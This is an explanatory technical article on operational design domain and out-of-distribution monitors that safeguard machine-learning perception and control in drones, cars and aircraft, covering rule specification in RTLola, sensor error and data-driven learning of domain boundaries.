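# Operational design domain monitoring and out-of-distribution monitoring as input safeguards for machine-learning controllers

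## What do the two monitors check, and why check inputs at all?

An input monitor is software that checks the data entering a machine-learning model while an aircraft, car or robot is using the model, and raises an alarm or rejects the data when there is reason to distrust the model's answer. Two kinds are common. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the machine is operating under the conditions its designers specified, such as a range of altitudes, a top speed or daylight. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an incoming image or sensor reading resembles the data on which engineers trained the model. Both are runtime monitors, the general term for components that check a system while it operates.

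The ODD comes from safety engineering for automated cars, and OOD detection comes from machine-learning research. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) reviewed both literatures in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* and found that they had grown largely in isolation, which is one reason to use the terms with some care.

### From the camera to the action

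These monitors protect learned controllers, in which a trained model either chooses the actions or provides the perception that the actions directly depend on. Engineers train such a model rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect examples, usually labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. Most of these models are deep neural networks, which hold very many such numbers in successive layers. TaxiNet, a research system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline, is one example of a learned controller.

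*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings. Perception software identifies objects and their positions in the recordings, planning software picks a course of action, and low-level controllers carry it out. Trained models can do the understanding, the deciding or both.

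A drone experiment at the German Aerospace Center shows where input monitors fit in a machine-learning system. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) studies an air taxi approaching a landing pad, using a six-rotor drone as the taxi and mannequins as people. A downward-facing camera feeds a neural network that draws a box around every person in view. If someone is on the pad, the aircraft has to abort the landing and, for example, use another pad.

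Each camera frame goes to both the network and the OOD monitor. The ODD monitor instead takes altitude, speed, tilt and position from a flight-control computer. Both results go to a "safety switch", which treats the network's boxes as trustworthy only if the flight conditions are within the specification and the image is in distribution. In the flight tests, the results went to an operator's screen on the ground. Neither monitor repairs the image or corrects the network's output, so a system that acted on the results would also need a fallback, such as a simpler controller, a human or a safe stop.

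A monitor can check the flight conditions and the image even when nobody can tell whether the network's output is right. Aviation has a standard for checking outputs, ASTM F3269, in which a safety monitor supervises a complex function's output and switches to a recovery function when it passes a preset threshold. Torens and colleagues extended this architecture to inputs. Output checks suit a quantity like bank angle, for which engineers can state a safe limit. A person detector's output is harder to check, because an empty list of boxes looks the same whether the pad is clear or the network has missed someone. A second, independent measurement would help, but Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

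### Why tests before deployment are not enough

Developers normally train a model on part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest. That accuracy is a fair guide to how the model will perform on further data of the same kind. Hodge and colleagues use the term "closed-world assumption" for the usual premise that training, test and operational data all come from the same distribution.

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, includes the same restriction in its definition of generalisation. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines generalisation capability as the ability to produce models that perform well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. A model can therefore generalise well in this sense and still fail in fog if its training data included no images taken in fog.

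*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows in a small experiment how far performance can fall when inputs change. A standard image-recognition network was tested on a public set of small photographs in ten classes, including cats, trucks, ships and frogs. It classified 93.7% of the original photographs correctly. Brightening the same photographs in three steps reduced its accuracy to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Only the brightness had changed, but the network now mistook a ship for a plane. Testing on the original photographs alone would not have revealed this drop.

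A fall in accuracy matters more because deep networks are often too confident in their wrong predictions, which Dario and colleagues list among the networks' known weaknesses. Part of the reason is how a typical classifier produces its answer. Its last step converts raw scores into percentages that add up to 100% across the classes it was trained to distinguish. Guérin and colleagues give the example of a frog shown to a cat-or-dog classifier. Neither answer is correct, but the classifier still has to divide 100% between cat and dog, and the arithmetic allows it to give 95% to one of them.

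More testing narrows the gap but does not close it. For conventional airborne software, engineers write requirements and verify the code against them, but Torens and colleagues note that DO-178, the established standard for such software, does not account for a model's dependence on data. Engineers cannot simply write the missing requirements, either. Dario and colleagues observe that designers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions and the task. For example, nobody can define in terms of pixels what a person on a landing pad looks like, or list every circumstance in which the picture might change.

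So the evidence from testing applies only if operation resembles the test. An input monitor checks this while the system runs. The two kinds of monitor use different criteria for resemblance.

### The operational design domain

An ODD monitor checks operating conditions against a written specification. *J3016* (2021), the driving automation vocabulary from the engineering association SAE International, defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system or feature is designed. These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that may operate only on a certain military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

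A brief change in conditions does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD. SAE International also describes a highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature can continue by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead, but if they disappear for longer, it prompts the human to take over.

EASA adapted the definition for aviation and made it narrower and more exact. Its ODD applies to the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the trained model. It is a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution specified by the designers. The distribution matters because a range alone can mislead. Suppose a person detector has an approved altitude range of 20 to 50 metres, but nine in ten of its training images come from 40 metres. The range doesn't show that the model was trained on far fewer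 images from 20 metres than from 40.

Under EASA's definition, the permitted range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another. For instance, a designer might set a lower top speed at dusk than at noon, because a camera needs longer exposures in poor light and motion then blurs the picture.

EASA has a separate term, operational domain (OD), for the conditions under which the whole system should work. It gives two reasons for distinguishing the OD from the ODD. Aviation already recorded operating conditions for whole products, but less formally than systems with machine learning require, and a description of the whole system is too coarse for choosing training data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) treats the step from OD to ODD as an allocation. As engineers divide a system into layers, they also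 divide its OD, and the layers with machine learning receive their own ODDs.

The drone experiment has numbers for both levels.

| Condition | Operational domain (whole aircraft) | ODD (person detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | four partly overlapping zones on the airfield |

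Torens and colleagues set the detector's limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. Altitude determines how many pixels a person fills, speed can blur the picture, and tilt changes the angle from which the camera views people. The difference between the two columns matters during landing. The aircraft must pass through the last 20 metres, so a flight at 10 metres is normal for the aircraft but outside the detector's design conditions. An alarm from the ODD monitor at that height means that the landing decision should not rest on the detector's boxes, even if nothing is wrong with the flight.

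For EASA, the ODD both guides the collection of training data and supplies the conditions to monitor in operation. Developers still largely decide how to write one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular format, citing the lack of further guidance for developers on the concept.

The wording of the definitions above, which come from Issue 02 of the concept paper, may also change. In June 2026 EASA opened a proposed Issue 03 to ten weeks of comment. The agency's first proposed AI regulations, published in November 2025, were still awaiting responses to public comments in September 2026, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

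### In distribution and out of distribution

An OOD monitor checks inputs against the training data. Statisticians treat a data set as a sample from a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible input. For the person detector, the training distribution reflects where the photographers flew, in which months, with which camera and over what kind of ground. An input is in distribution if it comes from that distribution, and out of distribution if it comes from a different one. As a rule of thumb, EASA says that data from another time, and possibly from other conditions or another environment, are likely to be out of distribution.

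Nobody can specify the distribution of all photographs that might be taken at an airfield, so the boundary between in-distribution and OOD images is a matter of convention. Researchers usually count the held-back test images as in distribution and build a set of OOD images for comparison. Guérin and colleagues use their brightened photographs to show how arbitrary the boundary can be. The network still classified more than 80% of the pictures correctly after the first step of brightening, and Guérin and colleagues see no clear answer to whether those pictures should count as OOD.

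Researchers distinguish two main ways in which inputs depart from the training distribution. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not what they mean. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The images differ in contrast and brightness, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. If x is the input and y is its correct label, the distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. A loosening camera mount or heavier fog than the designers expected can also cause a covariate shift.

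A semantic shift changes what the inputs contain. An example is the frog shown to the cat-or-dog classifier, which has no correct label for it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, reports that most research aims to detect semantic shift and that only some of it also aims to detect covariate shift. This emphasis does not fully suit vehicles and aircraft, which routinely face covariate shift from weather, darkness and dirty lenses.

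The specification and the training data do not show whether a given model will be correct on a particular input, so Guérin and colleagues define the model scope as the set of inputs on which that model is correct. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor uses the model's internal values or outputs to predict whether an input is outside this set.

The two input monitors apply different tests to the same image, as a dirty lens illustrates. For the last of their twelve flights, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent adhesive tape over the drone's camera to imitate blur. The drone flew its route at 40 metres and 5 metres per second, with the camera pointing straight down, all within the detector's ODD. The ODD monitor checks that the height, speed and camera angle are permitted, but none of its parameters describes the state of the lens. The OOD monitor computes each frame's brightness,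 colour saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and amount of edges, and compares them with the same measurements on the training images. Tape softens edges at any altitude, so it can change these measurements even when the drone is flying within the ODD.

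## How is an operational design domain turned into a check that runs during operation?

Engineers turn an ODD into a runtime check by choosing measurable conditions, setting limits and finding a sensor for each, and writing rules that a computer evaluates on every new reading. The drone that looks for people before landing, built at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), has four such checks: altitude, speed, camera angle and position.

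### Choosing the conditions and their limits

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* starts from a description of who will use the system, for what and in which scenarios. Developers then list the relevant conditions under four headings: scenery (anything fixed in place), environment (weather, light, radio links), moving things (including the vehicle itself) and values that other parts of the system feed to the learned component. Experts review the list for gaps.

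Developers can also identify ODD parameters by working backwards from accidents. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, did this for a car that parks itself. They started with a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object and drew a fault tree, a diagram that splits an accident into the events that could cause it. One event is a failure to detect the pedestrian, which can depend on rain, fog, light, the sun's angle and the car's speed. They made these factors parameters of the ODD.

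Each parameter then needs a unit and limits. In the parking study, fog was expressed as visibility in metres and divided into five classes, from above 1,610 metres to below 60. Rain counted as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour.

The DLR team had less evidence for its limits than such a table suggests. It set the speed limit at 10 metres per second because it regularly flew its drones at up to that speed and first tests at those speeds gave clear pictures. The camera points straight down from a fixed mount, so it tilts whenever the drone accelerates or brakes. The team first estimated that a range of 10 degrees either way would cover this. A geofence, a virtual boundary on a map, kept the drone over a small part of the airfield with a uniform background, away from the grass, trees, streets and houses that make people harder to detect.

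The ODD monitor checks these limits rather than the wider ones for the whole aircraft. The detector's limits are independent of one another, so any permitted speed is acceptable at any permitted altitude, but often one limit should depend on another. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance fitted rules with dependent limits to simulated parking runs. For a certain combination of lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule places the car inside the ODD up to 43.79 km/h and outside it above that speed. Under the same conditions, another rule places the car inside the ODD above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is at most 1.84 centimetres an hour. The two rules therefore contradict each other at 60 km/h in light rain. Such mistakes are easy to miss by eye when rules combine several conditions.

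### Finding a sensor for each condition

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* adds a column to the ODD table for the sensor that supplies each value. On the DLR drone, a flight-control computer provides speed, tilt and position directly. Since the camera cannot swivel, its angle can be calculated from the drone's tilt.

Altitude takes more work. The detector's limits refer to height above the ground, but the drone's satellite receiver measures height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface. The monitor loads a terrain map, looks up the elevation of the ground beneath the drone and subtracts:

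height above ground = satellite altitude − terrain elevation

For example, if satellite positioning gives an altitude of 215 metres and the ground is at 180 metres, the height above ground is 35 metres, which is inside the ODD. Over a 200-metre hill, the same altitude gives a height of 15 metres, which is outside the ODD. The altitude and the ground elevation must be measured from the same reference surface, or every calculated height will be wrong by the same amount.

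In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues checked recorded flights against an ODD. The flight log gave altitude in millimetres above sea level, while the ODD gave it in metres above the ground. Their printed rules add an offset of 180 metres for the site, so the limits of 20 and 50 metres become 200 and 230. A fixed offset works only where the ground is level. They also had to match names by hand, because "Altitude_m" in the ODD was "alt" in the log.

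To check position, the monitor compares the drone's coordinates with four overlapping geofences. Two contain landing pads, one contains a group of shipping containers that stand in for buildings, and one contains the end of the planned route. The overlaps let the drone move between tasks without leaving the permitted area. The monitor reports green inside a fence, orange close to its edge and red outside. Torens and colleagues added a virtual tube around the planned route and a timer that restarts at each waypoint. The timer detects when the drone stays on course but makes too little progress.

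### Writing the rules

The DLR drone's altitude, speed and camera-angle limits are written in RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams, which are sequences of values over time, such as successive altitude readings. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Saarland University and DLR developed RTLola monitors for DLR's unmanned aircraft.

An RTLola specification declares input streams, which come from sensors, and output streams, which it computes from other streams. Triggers are conditions that raise an alarm. A simplified specification for the drone's altitude could look like this:

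```
input altitude: Float
input terrain: Float
output height: Float := altitude - terrain
output falling: Bool := height.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: height) > height
trigger height < 20.0 "Too low for the person detector"
trigger height > 50.0 "Too high for the person detector"
trigger height < 25.0 && falling "Approaching the lower limit"
```

The fourth line compares the current height with the previous one, which `offset(by: -1)` retrieves. The first reading has no predecessor, so it is compared with itself. The last trigger fires only if the drone is below 25 metres and descending. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison to trigger a warning when a drone is getting closer to an obstacle.

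The actual DLR monitor computes height in a separate program, and RTLola compares the result with the limits. An interpreter on the drone's onboard computer evaluates the rules as sensor messages arrive.

Engineers can generate triggers automatically. In the workflow of Torens, Gupta and colleagues, they enter the ODD limits in a modelling tool, which exports them as a structured text file. A script then turns each limit into a trigger. The team tested the triggers on logs from real drone flights and from simulated airliner flights in which a script deliberately pushed the aircraft outside its ODD. The same triggers could later run on board.

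### Adding warning margins

An alarm at the limit comes late, because the detector is by then already outside its design conditions. The exported file for the drone therefore sets hard altitude limits at 20 and 50 metres and warning limits at 25 and 45 metres. It has no warning limit for speed.

The right width for the margin depends on how quickly the condition can change and how long the response takes. A drone descending at 1 metre per second crosses the five-metre margin in five seconds. A drone flying towards a geofence at 10 metres per second would cross a margin of the same width in half a second, which is too short for a human to do much. Torens and colleagues recommend setting warning limits with the reaction time of the operator or the backup system in mind.

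*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes ODD monitors for cars that detect when the vehicle is nearing a limit of its ODD and reduce its functions before normal operation becomes unsafe.

### Why engineers can verify and explain the rules

Each line of an RTLola specification is an equation with a defined meaning, so software can analyse the whole specification before the drone takes off. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues explain two such analyses in their tutorial. Both use a graph of which streams depend on which.

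One analysis checks that the monitor can compute every value. If stream A needs the current value of stream B, and B needs the current value of A, neither can be computed first, and RTLola should reject the specification. A stream may refer to its own past, as a running total does, because the past value already exists. Formally, the time offsets around any loop in the dependency graph must not add up to zero.

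The other analysis calculates how much memory the monitor needs. In the altitude example, the monitor has to store only one previous height. Engineers therefore know before the flight that the monitor will not run out of memory, however long the drone stays in the air. They can also compile the specification into ordinary program code or into a circuit design for a reconfigurable chip. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* that RTLola has formally verified compilers, which means that mathematical proofs cover the translation from rules to running code.

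Rules that combine permitted and forbidden conditions need a different kind of check. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates an ODD into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the formulas or establishes that none exist. If no situation can satisfy the ODD, its rules contradict each other. When the current conditions are added, the solver determines whether the vehicle is inside the ODD.

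In one example, a parking assistant's ODD requires a space longer than 12 metres on a curve. It excludes spaces that both have a puddle or snow and lie on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. A 13-metre space on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder, meets the requirement but is also excluded, so the solver reports that it is outside the ODD. The tool also handled an ODD with 1,000 variables, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations it checked. An engineer could find the clash between the two parking rules above by asking a solver for a situation that meets the conditions of both.

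None of this proves that the limits are right. For example, a proof that the monitor raises an alarm below 20 metres does not show that the detector works at 21 metres. Showing that requires flight tests. In such tests, the DLR detector did far better inside the ODD than across all flights. The rules are also difficult to write, according to *Leveraging Static Analysis* (2023), which presents an editor for RTLola and treats an understandable specification as essential for certifying autonomous aircraft.

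Simple rules make alarms easy to explain. A pilot who is told that the drone is too low for the person detector knows what is wrong and what to try. In the DLR design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects images, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot still sees the camera picture and can look for people without the detector.

### Standard lists of conditions

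Developers of automated cars can base their list of operating conditions on the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which ISO lists as current. The standard sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and for the format of an ODD written with it. It applies mainly to vehicles at levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, which drive themselves within a limited ODD. It does not cover how to monitor these conditions. In Britain, BSI's *PAS 1883* (2025), formerly a separate taxonomy, is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

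ASAM (2025), an industry standards association, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025. OpenODD lets developers write an ODD in machine-readable form, as structured text or a spreadsheet, with rules that include or exclude conditions. It can also describe the "current operational domain", the conditions at a given moment, which a monitor has to compare with the ODD. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a Volkswagen engineer outlined OpenODD's implementation at the company's subsidiary MOIA America during a 2026 seminar.

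Aviation has no equivalent single list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes one taxonomy for all domains as infeasible and instead adapts the ISO 34503 table format to each use.

A condition can be written in a standard format and still not be measurable, although ASAM listed "measurable and verifiable" among its requirements in an OpenODD concept paper. Torens, Gupta and colleagues point out that an ODD can easily specify a cobblestone road, but a sensor may struggle to tell cobblestones from concrete.

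### Conditions without a sensor

Altitude and speed suit an ODD monitor because instruments measure them directly. A typical vehicle's sensors do not output a value for fog density or for how unusual a road layout is. The DLR drone's operational domain requires daylight and good weather, but none of its four ODD checks measures either.

Sometimes several other measurements can replace the missing one. Torens, Gupta and colleagues cite an ODD language with a DETERMINE statement, which could define light rain as droplets below a certain size and rainfall below a certain rate. A vehicle could also receive weather data from an external source. Both solutions add equipment or connections that can fail. Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that if no sensor can establish a condition, or the only suitable sensor breaks down, the system cannot determine whether it is inside the ODD and so cannot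 safely use the learned component.

Software has to interpret camera images to recognise conditions such as fog and road layout. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could do this without special training. The test used ten photographs for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, surface damage and weather. GPT-4o identified the condition in 40% of the photographs when given a plain list of labels, and in 73% when given detailed instructions divided among five specialised prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 73%, but only 69% on weather.

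Ünal and colleagues judged this too low for an onboard monitor, because a missed condition could let the system start when it should not. The photographs were also fairly easy, since each showed its condition clearly and most were taken in daytime. On a second set with broader, more common categories, Gemini found nearly 98% of the objects, but 29% of its detections were false. False detections in an ODD monitor can cause unnecessary stops, which are dangerous in dense traffic.

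Both models are now old, and newer ones may well be more accurate. But even a more accurate learned fog detector works reliably only under conditions like those it was trained on. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), which derives ODD boundaries from recorded data, excludes neural detectors because each would need its own ODD. A second model may still be useful, but engineers then have to show that it works in the conditions it is meant to detect.

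Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, consider automated trucks whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. To stop safely in heavy snow, a truck has to classify the snowfall correctly, recognise that it has left its ODD and then carry out the stopping manoeuvre. If it mistakes heavy snow for light snow, it will not begin the later steps, however carefully engineers have verified them. Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the fleet misses snowfall, and changing the sensors or narrowing the ODD if the rate is too high.

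### Measurement error at the boundary

Even direct measurements are inexact, but most stream-monitoring tools treat sensor readings as exact, according to *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes sensor error as a fixed but unknown offset plus a random part that changes with each reading. For example, if a terrain map is 2 metres too high, every computed height is 2 metres too low, and averaging more readings does not remove this offset.

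Their extension of the language, RLola, calculates with a range of possible values and raises an alarm when a chosen share of the range lies beyond the limit. In their example, a warehouse robot that must stay within a working area, the share is 65%. Suppose the drone's height could be wrong by up to 3 metres either way. A reading of 21 metres then means a true height between 18 and 24, and the share of that range below the 20-metre limit is

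(20 − 18) / (24 − 18) = 0.33

so the monitor stays silent, although the drone may be too low. At a reading of 19 metres the share is 0.67, and the alarm goes off.

RLola also tracks which errors are shared between measurements. The monitor subtracts one height from another to tell whether the drone is descending. Both heights contain the same fixed offset, which cancels out. Simple arithmetic on ranges would count the offset twice and make the result look less certain than it is.

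A stricter monitor raises an alarm if any part of the range lies outside the ODD. If sensor errors stay within their stated bounds, the ranges used by Krsmanović and colleagues always contain the true value, so such a monitor never misses a real violation. However, it raises more alarms while the vehicle is still within its limits. With an error of 3 metres, the drone could fly without alarms only between readings of 23 and 47 metres, losing 6 of its 30 permitted metres. The researchers tested ways to tighten the ranges on a simulated robot arm and reduced unnecessary alarms.

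### Conditions that nobody listed

An ODD monitor checks only the parameters in its specification. Under ISO 34503's convention, which *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* adopts, developers assume that any condition missing from the specification has no effect on the system. They are supposed to validate that assumption, but they can test only the missing conditions they think of. A fault tree helps them find conditions behind a known hazard, but is less useful for hazards nobody has thought of.

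*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) holds that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and that tree-like lists are too simple to represent an ODD. Richer models can record how conditions relate to one another, but people still have to decide what to include.

Even a careful list of limits may miss conditions that affect the model. Dario and colleagues note that limits on the whole system do not always match the limits of the data a learned component can handle. For instance, new markings painted on the landing pad would not violate any of the drone's four limits, but they could make it harder for the detector to find people.

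## Can the boundary of the operational design domain be learned from data?

Engineers can derive the limits of an ODD from data instead of writing them all by hand. They can draw a boundary around the conditions recorded in earlier operation, or simulate the system under many conditions and learn which ones lead to failures. Both methods can find limits that depend on one another, but people still have to choose the parameters.

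### Why experts struggle with combinations

Setting a limit for each parameter separately is often manageable, but ten parameters form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and any of these combinations might need its own limit. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues describe connections between parameters as almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on complex processes like weather. One of their examples is an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on the current weather and visibility.

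Inspecting the model rarely helps. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), an interview study, four practitioners reported that they could see the machine-learning model only as a black box, so they had no insight into how it fails.

Even a single limit can be wrong. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, gives the example of a learned component for take-off whose specified ODD covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Heavy cargo aircraft can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to leave these aircraft out, or they missed a requirement that would become apparent only in operation. In the example, there is also too little take-off data from below sea level to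 train a model, so the model's own domain starts at zero feet.

Kaakai and colleagues name two problems that a boundary learned from data can inherit. A "novelty" is a data point that satisfies every listed limit but would fall outside the ODD if the ODD included a missing parameter. An "inlier" is a data point that falls inside the ODD because of an error, such as an altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000. More data of the same kind corrects neither problem. For example, logging a thousand more flights without recording rainfall cannot show that rain matters.

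### Why a box or a hull encloses too much

The simplest boundary is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each parameter. Suppose a drone inspects landing pads slowly at 20 metres and flies quickly between them at 50 metres. The box around these records also contains fast flight at 20 metres, which never occurred.

A convex hull is tighter. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the data points. It excludes fast, low flight but still covers everything between the two groups of records, such as medium speed at 35 metres. If the drone has never flown that way, the records contain no evidence that its person detector works there. A hull also cannot have holes, so it includes any forbidden combination surrounded by permitted ones.

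### Building a boundary from recorded conditions

Christensen and colleagues let the boundary follow the records more closely. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor, and each anchor gives nearby conditions an "affinity" between 0 and 1. The affinity is 1 at the anchor itself and falls with distance along a bell-shaped Gaussian curve, known in this role as a kernel. For a single parameter, the affinity of condition x to anchor x_i is

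α_i(x) = exp(−(x − x_i)² / 2w²)

where w is the width of the curve. With several parameters, each has its own width, and the scaled squared distances add up. The affinities to all N anchors then combine into one number:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × (1 − α_2(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The same formula gives the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. One close anchor is enough to produce a high value, and several moderately close ones together can also produce one.

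For illustration, take a drone with recorded altitudes of 20, 30 and 40 metres and a width of 5 metres for each anchor.

| Altitude to check | Affinity to 20 m | Affinity to 30 m | Affinity to 40 m | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 45 m | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 50 m | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the upper boundary of the ODD lies just below 46 metres, so altitudes of 35 and 45 metres are inside and 50 metres is outside. Because the combined value falls gradually, a monitor could also use a higher threshold to warn the operator before the drone reaches the boundary.

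Engineers can set the threshold by holding out some of the records, computing their affinities and choosing a value that at most a chosen share of further records, such as 10%, should fall below. This is a form of conformal calibration, and it assumes that future operation resembles the records. It limits how often the monitor excludes conditions that belong inside the domain, but not how many unsuitable conditions the boundary lets in.

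The software excludes conditions already known to be unsuitable by shrinking kernels. Suppose the drone must not operate at 45 metres, and engineers want an affinity of at most 0.1 there. The software picks the anchor that contributes most to the affinity at that height, here the one at 40 metres, reduces the square of its width by a fixed factor, and checks again. With a factor of one half, three rounds lower the affinity at 45 metres from 0.61 to 0.03. They also lower it at 35 metres from 0.85 to 0.62, although nobody had reported a problem there. In 72 test configurations on synthetic data, Christensen and colleagues found that such adjustments excluded at most 5% of the valid test points previously inside the boundary.

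The widths also matter because many small contributions add up. A hundred anchors that each contribute 0.01 produce a combined affinity of 0.63. With fixed widths, a larger data set can extend the boundary into conditions with no records. In one synthetic test, the furthest point wrongly included lay 1.0 units beyond the true boundary with few anchors and 3.4 units beyond it with many. Christensen and colleagues instead calculate the widths from the typical gap between neighbouring records, which reduced the overshoot to 0.1 units. They also merge records that differ by less than the sensors' resolution, so that a drone hovering at 30 metres doesn't add a new anchor with every log entry.

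They prove that with these widths the learned region converges to the true one as the number of records grows. The proof assumes that the records are spread evenly over the true region, but flight logs are concentrated in the few ordinary conditions where aircraft spend most of their time.

### How well the learned boundary matched known ones

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial shapes with known boundaries, using 1,000 anchors for each. They scored each learned region by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered. For two separate discs, the kernel method scored 0.86 and the convex hull 0.49. For a banana-shaped region, the scores were 0.78 and 0.34.

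On a ring, the kernels scored 0.89 and the hull 0.90. The hull wrongly includes the ring's hole, but this lowers its score only slightly because the hole takes up a sixteenth of the full disc. The hull's errors were worse, however, lying on average more than twice as far from the true boundary as the kernels' errors.

More parameters make the problem harder. For a region with five parameters, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points outside the region. Calibrated thresholds excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points across three artificial regions, including that one.

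The aviation test used two research versions of a collision-avoidance system, a vertical one that recommends climbing or descending and a horizontal one that recommends turning. The vertical version had 622,110 recorded states, each with the relative altitude of the other aircraft, the aircraft's own climb rate, the time until the two aircraft are closest and the previous recommendation. The horizontal version had 385,925 states with seven parameters. Both had a known ODD, so Christensen and colleagues could check the learned boundary against it on a million test points per system.

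More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged to the known ODD. However, with the threshold set to exclude 10% of further records, the method recognised only 59% of the permitted points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The records contained no states from large parts of the permitted ranges. A monitor built this way would accept most of an ordinary flight, because ordinary flights resemble the records. But it would reject many unusual conditions that are permitted, and a pilot may need the system most in an unusual encounter.

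The calibrated thresholds were about 0.99 for both systems, so an affinity of 0.95 would count as outside the domain. Affinity is therefore not a probability of being safe.

The known ODDs in this test were simple boxes, in which no variable's limits depend on another variable, so the comparison did not show whether the method can recover such interactions. A second test came closer to showing this. The researchers cut a region out of the vertical system's ODD where the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most 8 seconds from their closest point. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points in this region. The kernels accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after the researchers supplied records from the region as points known to be outside the ODD. The last improvement depends on knowing about the region beforehand, since shrinking the kernels guarantees exclusion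 only at the points supplied.

The method also treats headings as ordinary numbers, so 179° and −179° count as far apart although they differ by only 2°. On board, the monitor has to compare the current conditions with every anchor it stores, but a subset of the anchors may be enough. In the vertical system, random samples of 5,000 records covered as much of the known ODD as the full set did.

### Learning from simulated failures

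A log records the conditions in which a system has operated, but not necessarily whether it worked in them. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) start from failures instead. They use a flight simulator to study TaxiNet, whose neural network uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. A controller then steers the aircraft based on that estimate.

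Engineers first describe the range of situations to simulate. In the TaxiNet example, the time of day varies from 6 am to 6 pm and it rains in a third of the runs. The aircraft starts up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. The simulator renders the camera images, and the real network and controller respond to them. Software then checks each run against a safety requirement, such as not being more than 2.5 metres off the centreline for more than ten time steps.

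The next step removes everything that the aircraft could not reliably know in operation, such as the exact position of every object, which is available in a simulator. Torfah and colleagues suggest basing the TaxiNet monitor on the weather and time of day, and leaving out the camera images and the network's output. The monitor then does not rely on the component it checks.

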